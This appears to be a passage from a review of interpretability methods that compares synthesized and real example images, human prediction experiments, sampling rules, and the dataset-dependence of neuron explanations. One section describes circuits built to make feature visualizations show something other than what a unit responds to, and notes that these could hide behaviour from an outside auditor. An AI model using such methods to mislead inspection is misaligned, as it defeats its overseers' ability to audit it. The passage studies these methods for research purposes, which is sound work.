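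Han and colleagues tested 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. In the deepest layer tested in one model, their score for writing new texts that activate the feature rose from 0.12 with the existing labels to 0.67 with their method. Predictions of activations on other texts improved less, and in one layer they did not improve. The larger gain in writing is unsurprising, because the method involves practice at writing activating texts.

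Such tests can also confirm an explanation that is too narrow. If a model explains a feature that responds to dogs or grass as "dogs", every text it writes about dogs will activate the feature, so no failed test will prompt it to try a text about an empty lawn. Keeping several explanations helps, but if the ten starting texts all describe dogs on lawns, all four explanations might still be about dogs. The scoring instructions in *SAEExplainer* (2026) make this problem worse. A model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that have nothing to do with the explanation, so "dogs" would probably get a perfect score.

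### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to make an image that maximizes the summed activations of the neurons behind an image classifier's prediction. *DEXTER* (2025) instead optimizes a text prompt so that the image generator Stable Diffusion produces a picture that activates chosen neurons in a classifier.

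Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, apply feature visualization to SAE features inside Stable Diffusion. Optimizing without a starting image produced noise, so they start from an image generated with the feature artificially boosted. Synthesis was still useful for one feature whose dataset examples had no object or texture in common. The optimized images all showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and only then was it clear that the dataset images shared a diagonal composition.

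For text, the loop of writing, testing and revising has become popular. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop in which AI agents test hypotheses about SAE features against actual activations. But real examples are still important for large surveys of vision models. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people annotated 6,600 features by looking at the images and patches that activated each feature most.

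### The argument from causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* makes the classic case for synthesis. Real examples also contain things that merely occur alongside whatever activates the feature. Optimization keeps only what raises the activation, so the result shows people what activates the feature.

Real examples can mislead people about what activates a feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) shows that the patch where a feature is most active often isn't what activates it, because vision transformers mix information from the whole image. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed the eyes and nose. Yet the researchers discovered this with real images, by tracing which patches drove the activation and then inserting those patches to check.

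A varied dataset can also separate correlated things without synthesis. For example, photographs of empty lawns can help show whether a model's concept responds to dogs or to grass. Looking at weaker activations helps too, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert themselves point out. Synthesis is most valuable when photographs of one thing without the other are too rare to find.

The claim that optimization keeps only what raises the activation is harder to defend. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, warn that constraints on the optimization may affect how faithfully an image shows what causes the activation. In the shape-and-checkerboard example, the penalty hid the pattern with the larger effect. Constraints can also add unrelated details. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that rewarding a feature's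 images for differing from one another can make details such as eyes appear. At one stage of image generation, Szokalski and Modrzejewski's optimized images for a "human figure" feature were plain pictures that resembled the starting image.

Even if everything in a synthesized image raises the activation, it may have no role in ordinary photographs. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimized a raw channel of Stable Diffusion to an activation of 14.3, above its normal range of 3 to 5, and got a jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. The jumble fit the channel's dataset examples, which were all animals, but it was a poor guide to what a typical input looks like.

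People can also misread a clear image. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose optimized image appeared to show the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of optimized images, some without eyes, suggested that the neuron responded mainly to fur texture. Dataset examples supported this, including a spoon with a similar color and texture. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 experiment, optimized images gave people no substantial advantage over real ones in predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph.

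### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how they treat photographs. They began with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. Then they trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from feature visualization, which are easy to tell apart. Their circuit combines these into a new unit, $A$:

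$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)),$$

where $k$ is a large constant. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the donut term falls below zero and disappears, leaving $A = F$. During visualization, $E = 0$ and the feather term disappears, leaving $A = D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

With such circuits, the researchers could swap the visualizations of a whole layer or make units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method needs no classifier. It adds units that are inactive for photographs and respond only to the unusually high activations that optimization produces. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

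A company could in principle use these tricks to hide something from an outside auditor. The tricks don't show that visualizations of ordinary networks are wrong, because nobody has tampered with most networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified network, InceptionV1, using visualizations of its output classes. If an airplane visualization explains how the network recognizes airplanes, it should activate many of the same units in the layers before the output as airplane photographs do.

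For each layer, they measured the correlation between the activations for a visualization and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that, on average, two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two photographs of different classes would score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored roughly 0, meaning that airplane photographs were about as similar to pizza photographs as to an airplane visualization. The scores rose only in the last third.

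A good visualization can score below 1 because it may leave out things that photographs share but that don't cause the activation, such as the blue sky in many airplane photographs. A score near 0 is much harder to justify, since wings should make an airplane photograph more similar to an airplane visualization than to a photograph of pizza well before the final layers. The experiment covered only output classes and the 2017 method, so it doesn't show whether MACO or visualizations of SAE features have the same problem.

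### What a maximum can guarantee

Could a better optimizer solve these problems? Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect one would leave a large gap. They assume that a viewer gets the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer then uses any rule at all to predict the activation for other images. Always guessing halfway between the two values gives an error of at most

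$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error if the viewer knows only that the feature belongs to a neural network. For any feature and any rule, another possible feature has the same two images and values but gives the rule a maximum error at least this large. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the network went through ordinary training doesn't help.

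Linear features have the same problem if they have more than one input. With dogs and grass as the two inputs, here is the invented feature beside two others:

| Image | Dog adds 5, grass adds 4 | Dog adds 1, grass adds 8 | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Dog indoors | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Cat on a carpet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimizer could produce the same picture of dogs and grass for all three, and the cat on a carpet could be the lowest example for each. The viewer couldn't tell from these two images whether an empty lawn gives 0, 4 or 8.

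The theorems do offer guarantees under stronger assumptions. The two images are enough if the feature is constant or a linear function of a single input. If the viewer knows that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes, the images can also show which extreme a new activation is closer to. We rarely know that the features of real networks meet these assumptions.

However, these results describe the worst case. The error in the first theorem is the largest over all possible images, including static that nobody will ever show the network, and the alternative feature only has to be possible, not likely. The viewer also sees only two images. So the theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that visualizations are usually uninformative.

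The photograph with the highest activation is also a maximum, over a smaller set of images, so we learn no more from it about the response to an empty lawn than we do from an optimized image. The theorems are therefore better arguments against showing only extreme examples than against synthesizing examples. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with dataset examples, although they warn that someone can manipulate those too.

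### Artificial stimuli and useful distortions

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about whether to study vision with artificial or natural images. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing it simple shapes. In a 2005 article, Felsen and Dan argued for using natural scenes, because models built from responses to artificial patterns may fail to predict how cells respond in ordinary vision. Rust and Movshon replied in a companion article that natural scenes vary in too many ways at once to show what a cell responds to. They proposed building models with artificial stimuli and testing them with natural ones. This is close to Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualizations only for exploration. Since then, some neuroscientists have used feature visualization to design images for their experiments.

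An optimized image distorts a feature's normal behavior, but a distortion can still be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts two scientific models that contain falsehoods. The ideal gas law leaves out interactions between gas particles, which make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. A Dutch pollution model was based on the false assumption that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, which unfairly shifted the blame to farms. To tell a legitimate idealization from a deceptive explanation, Sullivan asks what the explanation is for, whether its simplifications suit that purpose, whether it passes a test based on the relevant standards, and whether its users understand its limits. One such test is to remove everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the outcome stays the same. Sullivan applies these questions to other explanation methods, but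 they work for optimized images too. An image of snouts and grass is a fair idealization for showing what drives the dog-and-grass feature to its maximum. It fails for predicting the feature's response to ordinary photographs, because it suggests that a dog without grass might not be enough to activate the feature.

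## Human experiments comparing real and synthesized examples

Optimized images were popular for years before anyone measured whether they help people predict what a unit inside a network responds to. Borowski and colleagues ran the first such test and included ordinary photographs only as a baseline. To their surprise, people predicted more accurately with the photographs. Later experiments mostly had the same result, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on what people have to predict.

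### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues used InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier that most early work on feature visualization used. Each unit in their experiments is a channel, one detector that the network applies at every position in an image. A unit's activation is the average of the channel's responses over all positions.

The main task was a forward-prediction test. Participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, chose between two new photographs, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. The references were photographs in some blocks of trials and optimized images in others, and some blocks had no references.

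Ten people familiar with image networks did this for 45 units. They were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimized images. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The optimized images helped a great deal, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs. When they answered correctly, people were also more often highly confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster.

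In a second experiment, 23 people saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without weakly activating ones for contrast. They were more accurate with photographs in all four arrangements. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the original comparison online for nine of the units, showing photographs to 130 people and optimized images to another 130.

| Experiment | People | Photographs | Optimized images |
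|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Laboratory, nine strong and nine weak references, 80 units | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| Laboratory, a single strong reference | 23 | 73% | 65% |
| Online, nine strong and nine weak references | 260 | 84% | 65% |

The online participants were less accurate overall, but the gap between the two kinds of reference was almost twice as large as in the original experiment. The result therefore doesn't depend on testing ten specialists in a darkened room, as the original did.

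Expertise made no significant difference either. Ten of the 23 people in the second experiment knew about image networks, and the other 13 heard only that a "computer program" had "favorite images". Both groups did better with photographs than with synthesized images. With so few people in each group, a modest benefit of expertise could have gone unnoticed.

Some critics suspected that published visualizations look good because researchers choose the clearest ones. Borowski and colleagues therefore included nine units that looked especially easy to interpret. People did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, and photographs still helped them more than visualizations did.

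The averages don't show some large differences between units. For one unit, four of the ten participants were right when they saw optimized images, and nine were right when they saw photographs. These results were reversed for another unit. Ten answers per unit are too few to settle much, but they suggest that people might do best with both kinds of image.

### What the choice task rewards

The experimenters' choice of test images favored the photographs over the synthesized images. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 photographs by activation. The strongly activating references and the correct answers all came from the top 110, and the wrong answers came from the bottom 20. More than 99% of the photographs could not appear in a trial for that unit.

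If a unit responds to feathers, the correct answer will probably show a bird, as the top photographs do, so someone who thinks the unit responds to birds or sky will still choose correctly. An optimized image of only feathers gives the viewer less to match, even if it shows more accurately what activates the unit. The background details in photographs help people choose correctly in this task, although they make photographs poor evidence about what causes the unit to respond.

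This explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it with natural query images that show the feature outside its usual surroundings, such as a photograph of a feather boa on a dressing table. If the advantage of photographs shrank, matching backgrounds had probably produced part of it.

People can also pass the task by elimination. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said the answer was obvious once they had recognized the weakly activating photograph. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well this strategy works. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Without elimination, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for units in ResNet-50, a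 widely used image classifier, and 53.6% for units in the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

Photographs also worked better than optimized images when people saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so elimination can't account for their whole advantage. It may explain part of the larger gap when people saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, since an optimized image of what a unit responds to least can be hard to match to a real photograph.

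Another problem is that the optimized images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization when the activations matched, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything, so they used the fully optimized images in the experiments. This is a fair comparison of two methods that researchers use, but it doesn't show how photographs and synthesized images would compare at the same activation.

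### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of feature visualization could reply that the choice task doesn't test their main argument for optimized images, which is that these images isolate what causes a unit to activate. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test of that claim. Someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict how it changes when part of an image is hidden.

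The experimenters took a photograph that activated a unit very strongly and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. For a unit that responds to feathers, one square might cover a bird's wing and the other a patch of sky. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

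Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine optimized images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four optimized images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references at all

Fifty people in each group answered questions about 18 units in InceptionV1. Those without references were right 60% of the time, and every kind of reference raised this to between 66% and 68%. Optimized images helped, but no more than photographs. Showing both kinds together was no better, although researchers often do this and the differences between units in the earlier experiment had suggested that it might help.

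One possible reason photographs lost their advantage is that both options are copies of the same photograph, so a viewer can't use the background to choose between them, for example by noticing that only one shows a bird outdoors. But this test should also have favored optimized images most, and they did not outperform photographs.

The test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish the methods. The blurred photographs showed directly which patch mattered, yet they helped no more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. A rule that ignores the references and always leaves the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, as was a rule that covers the area with the least variation in color and brightness.

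Such rules work because image classifiers often respond to the main object. They leave little room for explanations to improve people's answers, and a square is a crude way to remove a cause such as a small beak or a texture spread over the whole image. People did better when the two squares had very different effects, which suggests that in some questions the effects were too similar to tell apart. With error margins of three to five points, the experiment is good evidence against a large causal advantage for optimized images, but it could have missed a small one.

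The procedure also can't catch every misunderstanding. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn under a blue sky, covering the dog lowers the activation of the invented dog-or-grass feature from 9 to 4, and covering the sky changes nothing. Someone who thinks the feature responds only to dogs will still answer correctly. To expose the mistake, the experimenter would have to compare covering the lawn with covering the sky, but the procedure always puts one square where it lowers the activation most.

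### A test of better optimized images

All of these experiments used the 2017 method of feature visualization. Fel and colleagues tested whether people learn more from MACO, their method for making optimized images that look more like photographs. They recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174 for the analysis.

The task again used two copies of a photograph with different parts covered. One group saw images from the 2017 method, two groups saw MACO images and a control group saw none. A mask hid the parts of each image that had mattered least during optimization in one of the MACO groups. Everyone answered questions about 19 classes, such as broccoli, llama and cowboy boot, in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

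Fel and colleagues had to change how they placed the squares after a pilot with 42 people. The pilot used the original procedure, and its control group was right 83% of the time because one square often covered only background. In the main experiment, the less harmful square instead covered another object or a different part of the same one.

Both MACO groups did better than the control group and the group that saw the older images. The paper reports that MACO without the mask added 0.92 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.92}$, or about 2.5. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a person who would be right 60% of the time without help starts with odds of $0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5$. MACO would raise these to about 3.8, or 79% correct.

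With the mask, the gain was 0.69, so the same person would reach about 75%. The older images added only 0.26, which would bring that person to 66%. This was not significantly better than showing no images. The difference between MACO with and without the mask was not significant either.

This is good evidence that the method of synthesis matters, so a poor result for the 2017 images shouldn't count against all synthesized examples. But no group saw photographs, so the study doesn't show whether MACO images work as well as real examples.

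The units also came from the output layer, where each represents a named class. Someone who recognizes broccoli in an optimized image already knows most of what they need for the test. A unit in the middle of a network may have no familiar name, so a clearer picture of it might help much less.

### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 might be unusual, so in 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the choice task on nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labeled photographs and others on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 of them judged each unit.

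With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. Neither size nor accuracy had made individual units easier to understand. Networks that classified images more accurately were no easier to understand from photographs and were harder to understand from optimized images.

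Photographs also helped people more than optimized images did in all seven networks where the two could be compared. The two vision transformers were excluded from this comparison because the researchers found no method they trusted for making optimized images of their units. One of the seven networks was a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Such training should make optimized images clearer, and people did learn more from them than from those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still much more helpful.

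People could also judge their own answers better with photographs. The answers they felt sure about were more often correct for almost every network when they saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw optimized images. Someone studying a feature usually can't check every guess, so it helps to know which ones to trust.

The optimized images may have had an unfair disadvantage outside GoogLeNet, the network for which researchers had originally tuned the method. Zimmermann and colleagues used a program to choose settings for each unit that made the images as varied as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs. Variety can add irrelevant details, so people might have learned more from less varied images.

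It is also unclear what participants learned about each unit. The instructions asked which set of reference images fitted a query better, so participants didn't need to think about the network. They got feedback after every answer, which could teach them how to match images, but they never saw the same unit twice, so the feedback couldn't correct a wrong idea about a particular unit.

Colin and colleagues' control experiment raises a different doubt about comparisons between networks. In the 2023 results, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. When the strongly activating references were uninformative, they also scored higher for ResNet-50, at 60.0% compared with 53.6%. The gain over those scores was therefore larger for ViT-B/32, at about 26 points compared with 23.

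Subtraction is not the only reasonable correction, however. If people get a proportion $b$ right without useful references, and informative references let them solve a proportion $u$ of the remaining trials, their accuracy is

$$a = b + u(1 - b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

This gives nearly equal values of $u$: $0.23 / 0.40 = 0.575$ for ResNet-50 and $0.264 / 0.464 = 0.569$ for ViT-B/32. The control experiment shows that small differences in raw accuracy mean little, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to understand.

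The same correction would be useful for comparing photographs with optimized images. Each type of image would need its own control, since weakly activating photographs may make elimination easier than weakly activating optimized images do.

### Recent work on vision transformers and SAE features

Recent human studies have moved from single units to SAE features and to newer vision models, but they haven't repeated the comparison between real and synthesized examples. Colin and colleagues' main experiment covered six vision transformers. Two had learned to predict human labels, and four were foundation models, which developers train on very large image collections for many uses. For each SAE feature, people saw a MACO image and nine strongly activating photographs, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph.

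Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words. Neither task has a wrong option to eliminate, which fixes one weakness of the older design. Clicks were scored on a scale where 50 is the average activation in the image and 100 is the peak. The larger label-trained model scored 86, and the four foundation models scored between 71 and 80. Models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to have more understandable features, which fits the 2023 result, although six models are very few for measuring a correlation.

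Everyone saw the photographs, the heatmaps and the MACO image together, so nobody can tell from these scores which helped. Testing one group without the MACO image and another without the photographs would have answered the question for current models. The earlier result for mixed references makes it risky to assume that both the photographs and the MACO image helped.

The study also gives a reason to distrust people's confidence that they understand a feature. Participants were most confident about features from DINOv2, a foundation model that learned from images without labels. Yet those features scored lowest for clicking, and people agreed least about how to describe them. This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings, such as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which 16 non-specialists judged SAE features more interpretable than neurons in every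 layer. They saw photographs with the most active patch marked but didn't have to predict anything.

Synthesis methods have also improved since MACO. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, rather than maximizing an activation. For units inside the network, it gives more weight to activity that contributes to the chosen unit, so that grass, for example, doesn't appear in the image for a beak detector just because many birds stand on it.

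Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods, including MACO. Their evidence that VITAL's images are easier to understand includes a user study. The other methods also synthesize images, so the comparison doesn't show whether photographs would explain a unit better. VITAL could still help with a comparison against photographs. It no longer pushes the activation as high as possible, so researchers could use something similar to make synthesized references that activate the unit about as strongly as the real ones.

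### The missing comparison at moderate activations

None of these experiments shows whether real or synthesized examples are better for learning how a feature behaves at moderate activations. The harder version of the 2023 choice task comes closest, but it made the queries less extreme while keeping the references extreme. Its low scores could mean that people learn little from examples in general, or only that extreme examples don't prepare people well for moderate queries.

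An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the source and the strength of the references independently. One group would see strongly activating photographs, another would see moderately activating photographs, and two more would see synthesized images at the same two levels. All four groups would predict responses to the same queries, drawn from across the activation range. The researchers would first have to run the synthesized images through the model to check their activations.

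Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for photographs is strongest for the fairly narrow task of recognizing other photographs that activate a unit very strongly. For now, top photographs are a better choice than images from the 2017 method, but it is an open question whether they are also better than MACO or VITAL images.

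## Strongest examples or a sample of the whole range

Thousands of real photographs may activate a feature, but a viewer will look at only nine or twenty, so a researcher has to choose which to show. Most researchers show the ones that activate it most strongly, which can be very unlike the rest. They could also choose photographs at random, choose some from each range of activation strength, or pick a representative set and add the cases it represents badly.

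### Random draws and bands

The invented dog-or-grass feature shows how much the rule matters. As before, 600 photographs of empty lawns activate it at 4, 300 of dogs indoors at 5, and 100 of dogs on lawns at 9. The table gives the average contents of nine reference photographs.

| How the researcher picks nine | Empty lawns | Dogs indoors | Dogs on lawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine strongest | 0 | 0 | 9 |
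| At random from all 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Three from each third of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Half from activations of 3–6, half from 6–9 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A random draw shows what the feature usually responds to, but 39% of such draws contain no dog on a lawn. Ranking the photographs and drawing equally from each third doesn't change the averages, because every third has the same number of photographs. It only makes unrepresentative draws rarer, and here the share with no dog on a lawn falls only slightly, to 34%.

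Bands can instead cover equal ranges of activation. The strong band then supplies half the examples shown, although it contains only a tenth of the photographs. The viewer sees all three kinds of input but could easily conclude that dogs on lawns are common, so the caption should give the number of inputs in each band.

Bands cut by rank and bands cut by activation value differ far more when a few activations are much higher than the rest. Suppose a million activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the expected maximum is 14.4. The top quarter by rank starts at $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, and averages only 2.4. Five random examples from that quarter have a 1.5% chance of including one that reaches half the maximum. If the range from 0 to 14.4 is instead divided into four equal intervals, with five examples drawn from each, ten of the 20 examples come from the strongest 750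 inputs and only five come from the 97% of inputs below 3.6.

Which part of the range the top ten examples cover depends on the size of the dataset. If the same feature activates on only 1,000 inputs in a smaller dataset, the expected maximum activation is 7.5. An input with that activation would rank about 560th among the million. Two researchers who both show top examples may therefore be showing quite different parts of the range.

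### A representative set with exceptions

Random and band sampling leave the final choice to chance. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) instead introduces MMD-critic, a method that searches for a good set. It first picks "prototypes", which together resemble the dataset as closely as possible, and then "criticisms", which the prototypes represent badly. Prototypes and criticisms are both real examples, so a prototype here is not an average.

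The method needs a measure of similarity, $k(x, y)$, which is 1 for identical items and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. For a dataset of $n$ items and a set $S$ of prototypes, it computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term does not depend on the prototypes. The second lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes resemble many items in the dataset, and the third raises it when they resemble one another. The program adds one prototype at a time, choosing the item that leaves the smallest discrepancy. Under certain conditions on the similarities, this search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction.

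To find criticisms, the program compares how similar an item is to the whole dataset with how similar it is to the prototypes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j).$$

It picks items for which $f$ is far from zero, with a bonus for criticisms that differ from one another.

The dog-or-grass example can be worked out by hand if each photograph is described only by whether it contains a dog and whether it contains grass, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.12. The search picks an empty lawn, then a dog indoors, then another empty lawn, and the discrepancy falls from 0.25 to 0.057 to 0.013. With these three prototypes, $f$ is −0.055 for an empty lawn, −0.022 for a dog indoors and 0.088 for a dog on a lawn. The criticism is therefore a dog on a lawn, which is the strongest kind of example and the only kind most researchers would have shown. Together,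 the four photographs cover everything that activates the feature.

The result depends on choosing the right number of prototypes. With only two, the largest gap is −0.187, for dogs indoors, because they make up half the prototypes but only 30% of the dataset. The criticism would then be another dog indoors, which adds no new information.

MMD-critic depends even more on the similarity measure. Kim and colleagues used the internal activity of an image network to measure how similar photographs were. For a feature in a different model, that measure might group photographs by breed or lighting and ignore what the feature responds to. MMD-critic also does not use the feature's activations, so a researcher would have to run it on inputs that activate the feature. As future work, Kim and colleagues suggest similarity measures based on the model being studied.

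They also ran a small pilot study in which participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a randomly chosen new photograph to one of them. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 55% with the same number of random photographs. Seeing all the images, 100 per group, gave 56%, about the same as the small random set. Participants answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking about a minute per question, compared with 1.4 minutes when criticisms were added.

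This study used random test photographs, so it tests the whole range more fairly than the tests with extreme queries. But only four people took part, a weakness Jitkrittum (2017) also raises in journal-club slides. Each person answered 18 scored questions across four conditions, so the apparent benefit of criticisms amounts to two or three answers. The larger gap between prototypes and random photographs is more promising, but it also needs a proper experiment.

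### One neuron, three concepts

All these rules choose from a particular dataset, and the dataset can change the answer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave about 625,000 sentences from four collections to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. One collection contained questions from the website Quora, two came from Wikipedia and one from online novels.

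The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meanings of various songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the strongest sentences began with a date and reported an event. In the novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and confident explanation of the neuron, but that explanation would have depended on which collection they used.

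Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had activated a neuron most strongly or been chosen at random. Both saw a pattern in the top sentences of 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activity, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors and have something in common. That would also explain why random directions had patterns about as often as neurons did. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the problem remained when the researchers removed these questions.

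Merging the datasets wouldn't necessarily help. When the researchers compared the top-ten activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all top ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other. A merged top ten would then come entirely from the first dataset and omit the pattern found in the second, even though that pattern is just as real. To show both patterns, a researcher would have to sample each dataset separately or include lower activations.

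Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran a test that used every sentence instead of the top ten. They split each collection into fifths by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each fifth. Five random counts rise or fall steadily across the fifths with probability $2/5!$, or 1.7%. Within a single collection, 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs had such a trend, and 1.9% had one in all four collections. If the collections were independent, chance would produce four trends in about one in 13 million pairs. Some directions therefore have a meaning that holds across datasets, but it is spread over the whole range of activations, and the top ten sentences usually share too many other features for a reader to notice it.

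The study covered neurons in one small model, and each activation described a whole sentence. SAE features are meant to be cleaner, so they may change less from one dataset to another, but a tidy set of top examples from one dataset is not enough to show that.

### How well a label fits weaker activations

Templeton and colleagues measured how well a feature's label fits at different levels of activation. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A rating of 0 meant the labeled concept was irrelevant to the text, 1 that it was vaguely related or not near the activating words, 2 that it was loosely related to those words, and 3 that it cleanly identified them. Strong activations consistently got high ratings, and the ratings fell as activations weakened.

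The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the decline could be steeper for ordinary features. Setting the weakest activations to zero can raise the ratings at the low end without much damage to the SAE's reconstruction, which suggests that some of those activations are noise.

A low rating can come from a label that is too narrow as well as from noise, because the judge compares each text with the label. Suppose someone labels the invented feature "dogs on lawns" after seeing its nine strongest photographs. A judge would give those photographs a 3 and might give both dogs indoors and empty lawns a 2. The ratings would fall as activation falls, as Templeton and colleagues found, even though the feature contains no noise. If the label were "dogs", the ratings would be 3 at activations of 9 and 5, then drop to 0 at 4. That sudden drop would strongly suggest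 that the label leaves out half of the concept, but it would be harder to see in an average over all activations.

Ratings by band are therefore most useful when they lead people to look at the examples that scored badly. If a label describes only the top of the range, those examples are the most likely to show how to correct it.

### What automated pipelines show the model

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which researchers run a model over a large body of text, find the examples that activate each feature most, and have another model summarize what those examples share. According to the paper, this approach began with OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons, and other researchers then applied it to SAE features. The paper also cites work finding that the resulting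 explanations can be too broad, or too vague to tell one feature from another.

Paulo and colleagues found that their descriptions of the strongest passages did worse on weak ones, which is one reason to mix in weaker examples. A pipeline can, for instance, give the model that writes the explanation 30 examples, made up of the top ten and five from each quartile.

The exponential example shows why the sample should include the top examples separately. If the quartiles contain equal numbers of inputs, 15 of the 20 quartile examples have activations below 1.4, and the other five average 2.4. Without the ten extra examples, which would run from about 11.6 to 14.4, the sample would almost never include a strong activation. Even with them, it would rarely include anything between 5 and 11.6. Fewer than 1% of inputs fall in that range, so the gap matters only if the feature responds to something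 different there. Adding a few examples from equal-width intervals of the activation scale would fill it.

Some recent pipelines still explain features using only their top examples. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) explains each feature of an image model using five of the ten images that activate it most strongly, then tests the explanation on the other five and five random images.

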